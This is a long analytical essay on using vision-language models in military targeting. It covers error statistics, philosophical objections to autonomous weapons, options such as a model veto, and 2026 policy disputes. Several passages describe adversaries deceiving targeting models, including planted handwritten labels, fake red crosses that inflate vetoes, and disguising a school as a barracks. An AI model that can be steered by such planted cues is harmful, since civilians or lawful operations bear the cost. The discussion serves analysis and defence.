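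As research accumulates, armed forces can also be expected to foresee more kinds of deception. Before 2021, few officers could have expected that a handwritten label would change what a vision system reported. Researchers have since published many such results, and a force that deploys a model without testing it against them can hardly call the deception unforeseeable. That shifts some of the responsibility from the officer who approved the strike to the people who tested, bought and authorised the system. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that opaque AI decisions can obscure accountability. Deception makes this worse because investigators must first establish whether the enemy tricked the model. If the armed force kept no record of the images and text the model received, investigators may be unable to tell a planted report from an honest mistake.

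## Whether skill at reading context can carry moral weight

If developers fixed most of the problems described so far, a vision-language model could tell a school from a barracks, resist planted reports and give the real reasons for its answers. The third premise of the argument for the perception-judgment split could still be true. It holds that the moral weight of a decision to attack lies in the judging, and a model that reads context well may not have judged anything.

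A machine's assessment carries moral weight if a person could justifiably rely on it in deciding to kill someone. The machine may not need to be a moral agent for this, since a surgeon can justifiably rely on a blood test in deciding to operate. But a patient usually consents to the operation and stands to benefit from it, while a person targeted by a drone does neither, so killing may require more than an accurate assessment. Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons have proposed four standards: good outcomes, the right reasons, someone who is responsible for the killing, and respect for the person killed.

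*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of autonomous weapons, contains a useful test case for them. An enemy command centre is in a city, next to an office building. Most of the people in the command centre are soldiers, but there are usually five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the command centre, or send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress and weapons. The attacker expects the drone to kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

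### Doing better than soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), argued that autonomous weapons need only behave better than human soldiers, not perfectly. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It has no fear or anger, and it can combine more information than a person can in the time available. Arkin also thought robots could avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. Scenario fulfillment may have contributed to an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he added that a machine could meet his standard without the full moral faculties of a human, and that there might even be a moral duty to use a machine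 that met it.

Some of these advantages don't apply to VLMs. Indifference to its own survival helps a robot in a trench, but it makes no difference in desk work far from danger. The drone crew watching the convoy in Uruzgan was in Nevada, in no danger, and still mistook the travellers for Taliban. VLMs are also prone to a version of scenario fulfillment, as when models counted three stripes, the usual number, on a logo that had four.

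Arkin also proposed something narrower than a general-purpose interpreter of scenes. He later recommended such weapons only for high-intensity wars between states and for specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding a perimeter. He calls the standard for these missions "bounded morality", meaning that the machine behaves well in the situations its designers built it for. A VLM, by contrast, attracts users because it will answer a question about almost any scene, but good results in one kind of situation are weak evidence that it will do well in others.

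It also matters what the machine is compared with. In the command centre case, the alternative is a bomb, and the drone is better because it spares some of the civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law would then require the attacker to use the drone. That seems right if those are the only two options and the expected numbers are reliable. But the comparison doesn't show that the drone is better than soldiers, who might tell a mop from a rifle more often if they entered the building, though at greater risk to themselves.

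### The missing human baseline

Showing that a machine outperforms soldiers requires knowing how often soldiers get it wrong. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, which is sympathetic to Arkin, says that his assessment of human performance rests mainly on a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and Marines deployed in Iraq. About 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17 percent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

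The answers are disturbing, but the survey asked about attitudes and didn't measure how often soldiers misidentify a man with a long object. It also counted kicking a civilian or needlessly damaging property as mistreatment. Trabucco and Heller conceded that no systematic comparison of human and machine errors exists.

Trainee officers in the Australian experiment were correct 77.6 percent of the time on the clearer clips, which could serve as a benchmark for a model. But a decision-support system would partly replace the work of a targeting staff that has a week, a file and a lawyer, and a score from short clips can't be the baseline for that staff.

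Counting a model's errors also requires knowing the correct answers. A tester can find out whether a building was a school, but has no established correct answer for whether an expected number of civilian deaths was excessive. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that over-reliance on computational models could displace the contextual, qualitative judgment that a proportionality assessment needs. A good record at identifying buildings and people would be evidence about a model's skill at distinction, but not about its ability to weigh lives against military advantage.

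### How many clean trials it would take

Even for identification, a short run without mistakes proves little. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask for which failure rate this chance drops to 5 percent, which gives an upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
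|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

OpenAI's models never marked the Minab school in Vals AI's 32 plain runs, but even if those runs were independent trials, the true failure rate could still be about 9 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one. Even 1 in 1,000 isn't an especially strict standard. If that share of strikes hit the wrong target, a campaign of 13,000 strikes, roughly the number the White House gave for the first 38 days against Iran, would include 13 such errors.

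The 32 runs weren't independent, because they all concerned one school. In the extreme case, where a model always treats the same site the same way, they count as a single trial, and one success is compatible with failure at up to 95 percent of other sites. A test set of 3,000 images has the same problem if it consists of 100 sites photographed 30 times each. In that same extreme case, 3,000 clean results count as only 100, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

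Comparing a model with people also takes many cases. Suppose analysts misidentify 2 percent of buildings and a model misidentifies 1 percent. Each would need to assess about 2,300 independent cases for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Even if their average error rates were equal, the risks could differ, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. An armed force has more chances to notice a problem when different analysts make a hundred mistakes over a year than when a model makes the same mistake a hundred times on the first night of a war.

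The trials also have to resemble the situations in which people will use the model. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) shows why this is difficult. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, sorted 2023 crashes involving self-driving cars by cause. In half of them, the car had apparently braked for an obstacle that wasn't there and another vehicle hit it from behind. Another 33 percent involved unexpected actions by other people. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated neither problem, and both emerged only on real roads. Failures they had anticipated caused the remaining 17 percent.

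She concludes that testing AI weapons only in simulation could leave such failures undiscovered, and recommends physical test ranges. Her evidence that language models reason poorly about space comes from GPT-4 and is out of date, but her conclusion about testing doesn't depend on it. She also rejects claims that AI drives better than people, on the grounds that human operators remotely assist all of these cars. A military trial could mislead in the same way. If a model and an officer rarely make mistakes together, that is a reason to keep using both, but it doesn't show how the model would perform alone.

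A VLM with better contextual reasoning could therefore meet the outcomes standard, at least for a well-defined identification task, but nobody has published evidence that any VLM does.

### Whether a machine can have the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) wanted an objection that better technology couldn't remove. They gave two, in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a critical commentary, sets out the first as a short argument:

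1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgment only if someone can codify moral judgment, that is, reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. So autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgment.

For the second premise, they drew on philosophers such as John McDowell, who held that any set of moral rules, however subtle, will eventually give an answer that strikes us as wrong. A rule such as "spare anyone who is digging" protects a man clearing a drain, but also a man burying a bomb. If we add "unless he is burying something", the rule no longer protects a man burying his dog. Each new exception needs further exceptions, and a sensible person seems to recognise them without a list.

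The commentary's best reply is to the first premise. Machine learning lets a system infer principles from many examples, so programmers don't have to state them. In 2015 this was still partly a promise, but VLMs have since made it a practical possibility. A model can often identify what it means when a man holds up a white cloth beside a trench, even though no engineer wrote a rule for it.

A defender could answer that a model's weights are a very long code. This makes the premise true but much less useful. McDowell argued that nobody can state rules that give the right answer when applied mechanically. A physical system could still respond correctly to cases, as human brains presumably do. The codification argument therefore no longer shows that machines can't exercise moral judgment. That doesn't mean they can, because learning from examples could produce good moral judgment or a poor imitation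 of it. And if no list of principles settles the right answers, a tester can't use one to check what the model has learned.

This reply does not refute their second objection, which is that deploying such weapons would be wrong even if they made moral decisions as well as humans do, because they can't act for the right reasons. Simpson (2024) summarises the objection this way in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* before rejecting it.

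The commentary tests this idea with a soldier who chooses morally wrong targets 20 percent of the time and a machine that does so 5 percent of the time. Only the soldier understands why killing needs a justification. Most people would presumably want the machine deployed if they lived nearby. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply with the cases of a soldier who joins up because he wants to kill people of a certain race but only ever kills lawful targets, and a sociopath who follows every rule but has no sense of why a life matters. Many of us would object to an army made up of such people, even if it broke no laws.

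They think the lack of right reasons always counts against using the weapon, but that saving enough innocent lives could outweigh it. Their objection is therefore compatible with using the drone instead of the bomb.

*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal. It argues that a weapon incapable of acting for wrong reasons is preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones. This answers the case of the racist soldier well, since a machine has no hatred to act on. It is less persuasive about the sociopath, whose fault is lacking the right reasons, because a machine lacks them too.

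Another reply is that the machine does not act at all. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, autonomous weapons "execute processes" for the people who deploy them, so only those people's reasons matter, just as they would with a bomb. This reply works for the command centre, because the officer knows what he is attacking and why. It works less well if he sends agents to destroy enemy trucks in a valley, because he has a reason to destroy enemy trucks but has never considered the particular truck that the agents choose.

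With decision support, the officer does consider a particular person. Suppose he approves a strike because a model reports that the man by the road is burying a bomb. "He is burying a bomb" can be the officer's own reason, as it would be if an analyst had told him. But it justifies the strike only if he has good grounds to believe the report. The model's explanation may not provide those grounds, since it may not reflect what led the model to its report.

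### Functionalism and tests of moral competence

Whether a machine could have reasons of its own depends partly on what having a reason involves. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, including its causes and its effects on behaviour, rather than by how it feels or what it is made of. On this view, a model could hold back because a man is surrendering, provided the surrender controlled its answer in the right way across many cases. For example, the answer should change if the man lowers his hands but not if his jacket is a different colour.

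The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* applies a similar approach to blame. It argues that a useful military robot would have to tell combatants from noncombatants, as soldiers must, and also interpret people's blame and respond to it properly. A robot that changed its conduct after criticism would be doing some of what we want from a soldier we blame. Critics can reply that the robot must also understand what it did wrong, since even a thermostat responds to correction. Functionalists would answer that understanding consists of a sufficiently rich pattern of responses, but targeting tests will not settle which side is right.

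Arkin counts a machine's lack of emotions as an advantage, but Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities indispensable to human moral decisions, such as empathy. Both could be right, because fear can make a soldier see a rifle that isn't there, while empathy can make him hold fire at a lawful target whose death would achieve nothing. The ICRC fears losing this kind of restraint.

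Researchers have begun to test language models for moral competence as well as moral performance. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Julia Haas and colleagues, 2026) defines performance as giving appropriate answers and competence as giving them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. A model could perform well by imitating the moral reasoning in its training data. The distinction resembles the one between accurate and faithful explanations, and researchers can test for competence in a similar way, by varying relevant and irrelevant details.

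Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that rewording a moral dilemma could reverse the advice of some earlier models, because most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" however the question was put. A model with this bias might oppose a strike when asked "Should we attack?" and support it when asked "Should we hold fire?" Newer models may do better, and a military buyer could easily test them for this bias.

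Passing these tests would be evidence that a model responds to moral considerations, but the model might still fall short of moral judgment. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as the point where thought becomes practical. When a person sincerely concludes that an attack would be wrong, we expect that conclusion to count against taking part. A model that writes the same conclusion and then supplies the coordinates on request is not committed to it. Developers could train the model to refuse, but critics would then ask whether it refuses because the attack is wrong or because training rewarded refusals.

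Better contextual reasoning could thus satisfy a functionalist's version of the right-reasons standard, but it would not be enough on its own for someone who thinks that acting for a reason requires consciousness or an appreciation of what death means.

### Who answers for the death

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft knows they are surrendering and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too much of a burden. Sparrow then asks who could be held responsible.

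Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't to blame if they warned the buyers of the risk, or if the machine had learned so much from experience that they could no longer predict what it would do. Punishing the commander could be unfair, because he sent the aircraft but didn't control its choice. The machine made the choice, but punishment has to make the guilty party suffer in a way we could take seriously, and Sparrow doubts that a machine can suffer that way. Yet he thinks someone must be able to answer for every death in a just war, because otherwise we treat the enemy like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, and later writers call the problem the responsibility gap.

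Since Sparrow rules out any targeting error, better perception can't close this gap. Greater skill could even widen it. The more a machine can work out for itself what to attack, the less its commander controls the outcome, and on Sparrow's view the less fair it is to blame the commander.

*Killer Robots* also describes a version of the gap that arises when a human makes the final decision. Sparrow's example is a fighter pilot whose computer shows other aircraft as icons marked friend or foe. If the pilot shoots down a friendly aircraft because the icon was wrong, it is unclear how far he is responsible. An officer who approves a VLM's label of "barracks" is in much the same position, except that the model also gives him a paragraph of reasons.

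*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) argues that the responsibility gap rests on an incoherent idea, a machine that genuinely decides but isn't responsible for its decisions. On its account, a machine that really decides should be responsible, and otherwise the people behind it are. Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers suggests that the idea is coherent, because a child with a rifle makes decisions but isn't fully responsible for them.

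But the comparison also weakens his conclusion. Recruiting young children to fight is a war crime in itself, and we blame the adults who do it even though they don't control each shot. We can likewise blame a commander for deploying a weapon whose behaviour he had no good reason to trust, although he didn't choose each victim. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes a similar view. It traces any violation to the person who deployed the weapon and considers whether the weapon was predictable enough for that mission. Arkin agrees that a human must always bear responsibility, because these machines have no moral agency.

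The law may also help. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* points out that courts have long dealt with people who direct others to do wrong. Those doctrines don't fit machines exactly, since they often presuppose that the person being directed committed a crime, and a machine can't form a criminal intention. Some philosophers have instead proposed that a person of high standing accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This guarantees that someone can be named as responsible. But if that person had no influence over the system, punishing them would be as unfair as punishing Sparrow's commander, and it would do nothing to make the people who tested the system more careful.

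For current VLMs, these replies seem stronger than Sparrow's argument. He himself compares existing weapons to other long-range weapons that can go astray, and a model that labels buildings isn't the independent agent of his example. In practice, many people contribute to one death, and each can blame someone else: those who trained the model, tested it, bought it, wrote the prompt, kept the database and approved the label. An armed force can reduce this problem by assigning each task to a named person in advance, but only if those people have the time and information to do their tasks properly.

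A model that describes images in words could narrow the gap by leaving a written description that an investigator can compare with the image. Sparrow says that grieving relatives deserve to know who is responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. If the model's output also included reasons, relatives would at least have something to dispute.

The same paragraph could also hide the gap. It reads as if someone had thought about the building, although perhaps nobody did. After a wrong strike, the file would contain a coherent justification and an officer's approval, much like the file on a carefully considered decision. An investigator could ask the officer what he knew about the building that didn't come from the model. If he knew nothing else, he approved reasons he never assessed. The paragraph isn't an account of his reasons, though he may be blameworthy for approving it,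 particularly if he had time to look.

### Whether the dead are owed a human decision

The dignity objection holds that being killed by a machine wrongs a person even when the machine has chosen a lawful target. Peter Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) drew on due process to argue that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered the decision. A defendant is entitled to have people hear his case as well as to a correct verdict. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that delegating these decisions to machines dehumanises war further and removes a chance for someone to deliberate. He called for a moratorium, which Arkin supported despite disagreeing with him about what such machines could eventually do.

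An obvious reply is that careless humans wrong the people they kill just as badly. The bomb kills the cleaner in the command centre without anyone having thought about him as an individual. It is hard to see why killing him with a drone that at least examines him, but mistakes his mop for a rifle, is less respectful. Gunners also shell positions they can't see, and most people don't think this alone violates the dignity of the soldiers who die.

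This reply shows that having a human involved isn't enough for respect, but not that respect is possible without one. A careless officer wrongs the cleaner because he could and should have thought about him. A machine that can't appreciate what a life is worth can't neglect him in this way. Defenders of the dignity objection can therefore condemn both deaths, but they need a further argument that human consideration is necessary. The comparison with a court only partly supplies one, since soldiers routinely and lawfully kill enemies without hearing their case.

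One argument holds that a soldier agrees to give up his right not to be attacked, but only to enemies who can understand the moral reasons for and against killing him. A machine that kills him without understanding them violates that agreement, however accurately it identifies him. Oddly, this argument protects soldiers more clearly than civilians, who never gave up the right. Its defenders must also explain why guided missiles are acceptable. They would probably answer that a human chose the missile's target, but that may also be true of some autonomous weapons.

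Others define respect by conduct. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes a basic standard under which actions in a just war must be militarily necessary, distinguish combatants from noncombatants, avoid targeting noncombatants and minimise incidental harm to them. A weapon meets the standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would, and better contextual reasoning would help a machine do that. However, this version of dignity adds little to the outcomes standard, and Asaro could fairly say it leaves out what he was defending.

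Sparrow later gave accuracy more credit. In *Robots and respect*, he found that none of the criticisms he had surveyed showed that autonomous weapons are inherently incapable of discrimination, or ruled out their ethical use in constrained roles against particular kinds of target. He still thought that using them against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He then tried to trace the remaining unease to the respect that combatants owe one another. That seems the right place to look, but intuitions differ so much that the objection is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share the intuition behind it.

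### What perfect performance would leave standing

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser complained that most objections to autonomous weapons were contingent, because they depended on defects that engineers might fix. Imagining a model that never misreads a scene shows which objections are contingent. Such a model would recognise every surrender, medic and school, even when an enemy was trying to fool it.

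| Objection | With a model that never misreads a scene |
|---|---|
| Machines can't distinguish civilians, the wounded and the surrendering | Disappears |
| Machines make more identification errors than soldiers | Disappears |
| Machines can't weigh civilian harm against military advantage | Remains, because this isn't only a matter of reading the scene |
| Nobody can codify moral judgment | Learned models had already weakened it |
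| Machines don't act for the right reasons | Remains, unless functionalists are right |
| Nobody can answer for the death | Remains, though there would be fewer wrongful deaths to answer for |
| Killing by machine violates human dignity | Remains, unless respect is only a matter of conduct |

The objections that disappear are the ones with the clearest victims. Nobody needs a theory of dignity to object to a model whose mistakes would kill a hundred children. The surviving objections are harder to prove, and at least some of their defenders accept that saving enough lives could outweigh them. If a drone could spare all the cleaners, these objections would be a weak reason to use the bomb on the command centre instead.

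The three objections also have more force against some uses of a model than others. A model skilled at reading context would give an officer excellent evidence that a man is burying a bomb. If the officer considers whether killing him is necessary and decides for himself, the officer has acted for a reason, can answer for the death, and has thought about the man. The objections then lose most of their force, even though a machine read the scene. They regain it if the officer approves the model's label in a few seconds without thinking about the man, even if the label is correct.

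## Ways to redraw the division of tasks

A model that reads scenes well can help or endanger people, depending on what an armed force lets it do with the result. Existing policies and proposals contain four options. The force can limit the model to describing the scene, let it stop attacks but never start them, let it reason about anything while a person decides, or let it decide wherever tests show it does better than people.

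A satellite picture might show a walled compound that an old record lists as a barracks. The compound has a gate, two trucks and faint painted lines that could mark out a parade ground or a playground.

### Restricting the model to description

A model can be restricted to describing the wall, the gate, the trucks and the lines, leaving the staff to work out what the compound is. Villar makes the best argument for this in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*. She argues that decision-support software undermines human judgment when it turns data into finished target profiles, because the software has already selected which features matter and the operator no longer sees the context that gave them meaning. A tool that only presents the information it gathered leaves the legal assessment to the operator.

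An armed force could enforce the restriction by withholding the intelligence file, so that the old record can't influence the description. It could also require every statement to be one that a second observer could confirm from the picture alone. That test would allow "two trucks" but probably not "troop transport".

The main difficulty is that describing an image already involves interpreting it. A model may write "rifle" because men at checkpoints usually carry one, and a rule about its output doesn't change how it chose the word. The model also has to choose what to mention. A report that listed the wall, the gate and the trucks but left out the painted lines would be accurate but still suggest a barracks. Staff could give the model a checklist of signs of civilian use, but whoever writes the checklist decides in advance what counts as a sign.

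A strict rule can also remove useful warnings. In Uruzgan, it would have excluded the word "adolescents", which nobody could confirm from such poor footage, but it might also have excluded the analysts' earlier report of children. The rule seems more useful as a guide to writing reports than as a way to keep judgment out of them.

Military buyers also want more than description. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that Britain's Ministry of Defence chose 26 companies in January 2026 to build decision-support software for Asgard, a programme to find and strike targets faster. The ministry divides that work into "Sense-Decide-Effect", and the contracts cover the "Decide" stage.

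### Letting the model stop an attack

Under a veto rule, staff choose the compound as a target for their own reasons, and the model never proposes one. The model then compares the plan with the picture and the record, and stops or delays the attack if the lines look like a playground.

Arkin designed an early version for military robots, the "ethical governor". This software sits between the part of the robot that proposes to fire and the weapon, and it blocks any shot that would break constraints taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. In *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021), Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott proposed a more modest "minimally-just" AI, which would call off an attack if it recognised a protected symbol, a protected place or a basic sign of surrender. They contrasted it with a "maximally-just" machine that would also make ethical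 choices about what to attack.

Adding a veto to some existing weapons could only make them more restrained. In Schneider's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz describes missiles that have homed in on enemy radars since the 1980s. Nobody supervises such a missile after launch, so nobody would stop it if the radar turned out to be on top of a school. A missile that could recognise the school and turn away would be an improvement, even if it failed to recognise many others.

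The cost of a veto is the lawful attacks it stops. An invented example shows how this cost depends on the error rate. Suppose staff plan 1,000 attacks, and 5 of the targets are protected places. The number of lawful attacks the model stops for each protected place it spares is:

R = (1 − p) f / (p h)

Here p is the share of planned targets that are protected (0.005), h is the share of those the model catches (0.8), and f is its false veto rate, the share of lawful targets it vetoes.

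| | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected places spared | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lawful attacks stopped | 10 | 50 | 597 |
| Lawful attacks stopped per place spared (R) | 2.5 | 12 | 149 |
| Share of vetoes that are right | 29% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Time to recheck every veto, at 10 minutes each | 2 hours | 9 hours | 100 hours |

At a false veto rate of 5 percent, a binding veto is worth having only if hitting a protected place is more than 12 times as bad as blocking a lawful attack. Hitting a full school is clearly that much worse than failing to hit an empty warehouse. The comparison is less clear if the lawful target is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town.

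A veto is much less disruptive if it only delays the attack until someone has rechecked the target. Rechecking the vetoed targets would take nine hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000, and a building can still be attacked the next day. But 93 percent of the vetoes in that column are wrong, so officers may get used to overriding them.

An enemy can exploit the veto by putting red crosses, or patterns that the model mistakes for them, on most of his trucks. The false veto rate could then rise to something like the 60 percent in the last column, and if the veto is binding, the vetoed trucks would be safe from attack. The other side would presumably make the veto less sensitive or switch it off, and real ambulances would lose its protection too. Sending each veto to a person with other evidence makes the deception harder, because the enemy has to fool that person as well, but he can still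 cause more vetoes than the reviewers can check.

An adversary can also try to keep the model from vetoing a strike, for example by disguising a school as a barracks. This should leave the attacking force no worse off than it was without the model, provided its staff have kept checking. Suppose that 25 of their 1,000 original proposals are protected places, that staff catch 20 of these, and that the model catches 4 of the remaining 5. One gets through. If the staff stop checking because they rely on the model's veto, all 25 reach the model, which catches 20 and lets 5 through, as many as got through before the force had the model.

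The rule "stop but never start" can also fail without any enemy action. If staff submit every building in a village and strike whatever the model lets through, the model is choosing the targets. To prevent this, the force would have to record a reason for each target before the model responds.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, wants something between a veto and full delegation. According to Mail.ru's *Будущему оружию с искусственным интеллектом потребовался моральный кодекс*, a Russian report on a Guardian interview, he chaired a commission that in 2014 doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from combatants. He now wants developers to build moral limits into armed drones, so that the software assesses whether a target is lawful, whether it has identified the target correctly and whether civilians would die. He also thinks such a drone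 could itself attack lawful targets, including people, under some form of human control, which would give the software more than a veto.

### Leaving the decision with a person

The force can instead divide the work by authority. The model may reason about anything, including whether the compound is a lawful target, but a named officer makes the decision and is accountable for it. The officer gets a recent image and the original record separately from the model's account, and enough time to examine them.

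This arrangement still works as models improve, because it doesn't depend on what machines can't do. It also fits existing law. Horowitz points out that American law and policy require human responsibility for any use of force, whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous drone.

It's much easier to name an officer than to give him evidence and time. Villar's main complaint about having a "human in the loop" is that authorising an attack isn't the same as assessing whether it is lawful. An officer with no knowledge of the surroundings can only authorise it. If the image, the record and the label all come from one platform, he may not have independent evidence, even with all three in front of him.

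Armed forces also want to identify more targets than they do now. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, a European general says he wants to identify 3,000 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing one day's targets would take 500 hours, or about 63 officers working eight-hour shifts. At the 45 seconds per target that benvanroo's figures imply for Maven, it would take about five officers.

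Sixty-three officers isn't many for an army with the weapons to strike 3,000 targets, so the shortage of time looks partly like a choice. Finding recent independent imagery for every target would be harder, but staff can check fixed sites before a war begins, and American commanders said they had prepared parts of the Iran campaign for years. A drone that has lost its radio link is a more serious problem, because nobody can then review what it finds. A force committed to this rule would have to limit such a drone to a target a person had already examined.

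Few official formulas contain these details. Britain's current wording is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion. Like the American directive's phrase, it doesn't specify how many minutes an officer needs or what he should look at. An article on the site offers units five draft procedures to start from, because formal doctrine doesn't yet provide any.

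### Letting the machine decide where it tests better

Machines already decide what to shoot in some narrow situations. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on warships, can select and shoot at incoming missiles when there are too many for its operator to handle. Horowitz thinks the ethical arguments against autonomous weapons are "not that persuasive" if a weapon hits the right target more reliably than an 18-year-old soldier and a human remains accountable. If a model identified compounds better than the staff, insisting that the staff decide would mean accepting more deaths for the sake of a principle.

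The problem is deciding where the test results apply. Suppose a model beats analysts in tests on isolated military bases in the desert, and today's compound is at the edge of a town. Someone has to judge whether this scene is similar enough to the test scenes. If the model makes that judgment, the force is relying on an ability that nobody tested. If a person makes it, much of the contextual judgment stays with that person.

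Phalanx largely avoids this problem because its situation, fast objects flying towards a ship, is easy to recognise. A VLM's uses have no clear boundary, so someone has to set one. Test results can also become outdated when the enemy changes its disguises.

Horowitz doesn't think current language models are ready for autonomous weapons, and he says it is hard to know how to test them for this use. Better data may help. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that on 24 August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs. The deal lets Britain train its military AI on battlefield data, which could presumably also make tests more realistic. Cole and Wilkinson want the government to make testing mandatory.

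### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic took a version of this last answer in February 2026. The company wanted its contract to rule out using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to such weapons in principle. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, he said they might prove critical to national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. But he said that frontier models, the most capable ones, were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

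Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access to Claude for any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. When Anthropic refused, he moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might let foreign adversaries sabotage national security systems. President Trump also tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Anthropic sued (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

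Hours after Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement, which forbids using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI said it would enforce this by running its models only in data centres (the cloud) and not on devices in the field (the edge), since a weapon that may lose its connection needs a model on board. Horowitz has some sympathy for this distinction, because a true autonomous weapon generally has no data link to depend on.

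Critics replied that the cloud model can do most of the targeting work before the weapon loses its link. Transformer describes drones in which a cheap onboard computer checks whether an object is a target, while larger models run elsewhere. In Scout AI's demonstration, too, a large model planned the mission and smaller ones carried it out. If a cloud model chooses the valley, the type of truck and the route, keeping it off the drone makes little difference to who decided what to attack.

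Another of OpenAI's terms leaves high-stakes decisions to people where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The term is only as strict as those rules, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve every target. OpenAI also planned to help check compliance with classifiers, software that monitors how people use its models. A source familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that classifiers couldn't confirm whether a human had reviewed a target before the strike. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company doesn't get to make operational decisions.

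Horowitz considered Anthropic's position reasonable but the dispute needless, because as far as he knew the Pentagon wasn't asking for autonomous weapons that ran on language models. He also objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", since "nobody knows what they mean". Some 40 militaries have had weapons that select and engage targets since the 1980s, and a ban on all such weapons would include Phalanx. Tan (2026) also complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

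Villar's criticism is more serious, and is close to Shoker and Dorsey's complaint about red lines. Such limits treat a human's authorisation as the main safeguard, so they don't restrict decision support. Within days of Anthropic's refusal, the military was reportedly using Claude inside Maven to suggest and rank targets in Iran. Neither company's limit on autonomous weapons would have prevented this. Horowitz, too, worries more about senior officials trusting a dashboard too much than about drones.

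### What governments have decided

The United States is moving towards giving machines more initiative. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but didn't publish it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and its report appears in The Straits Times as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The doctrine's new chapter on future targeting describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This is the reverse of a machine veto, because the machine starts the attack and the person can stop it. According to the chapter, the speed of war may also require completely autonomous systems. The document calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't provide any.

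The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The statement describes current practice, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine chapter, which describes the future.

In a memorandum in early June, Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The memorandum also calls for AI that is reliable, steerable and controllable (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. A revision might matter less than the attention to it suggests. Horowitz, whose former office rewrote the directive in 2023, says it governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while the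 law of war and separate guidance govern a commander's decision to use force.

Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for it (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

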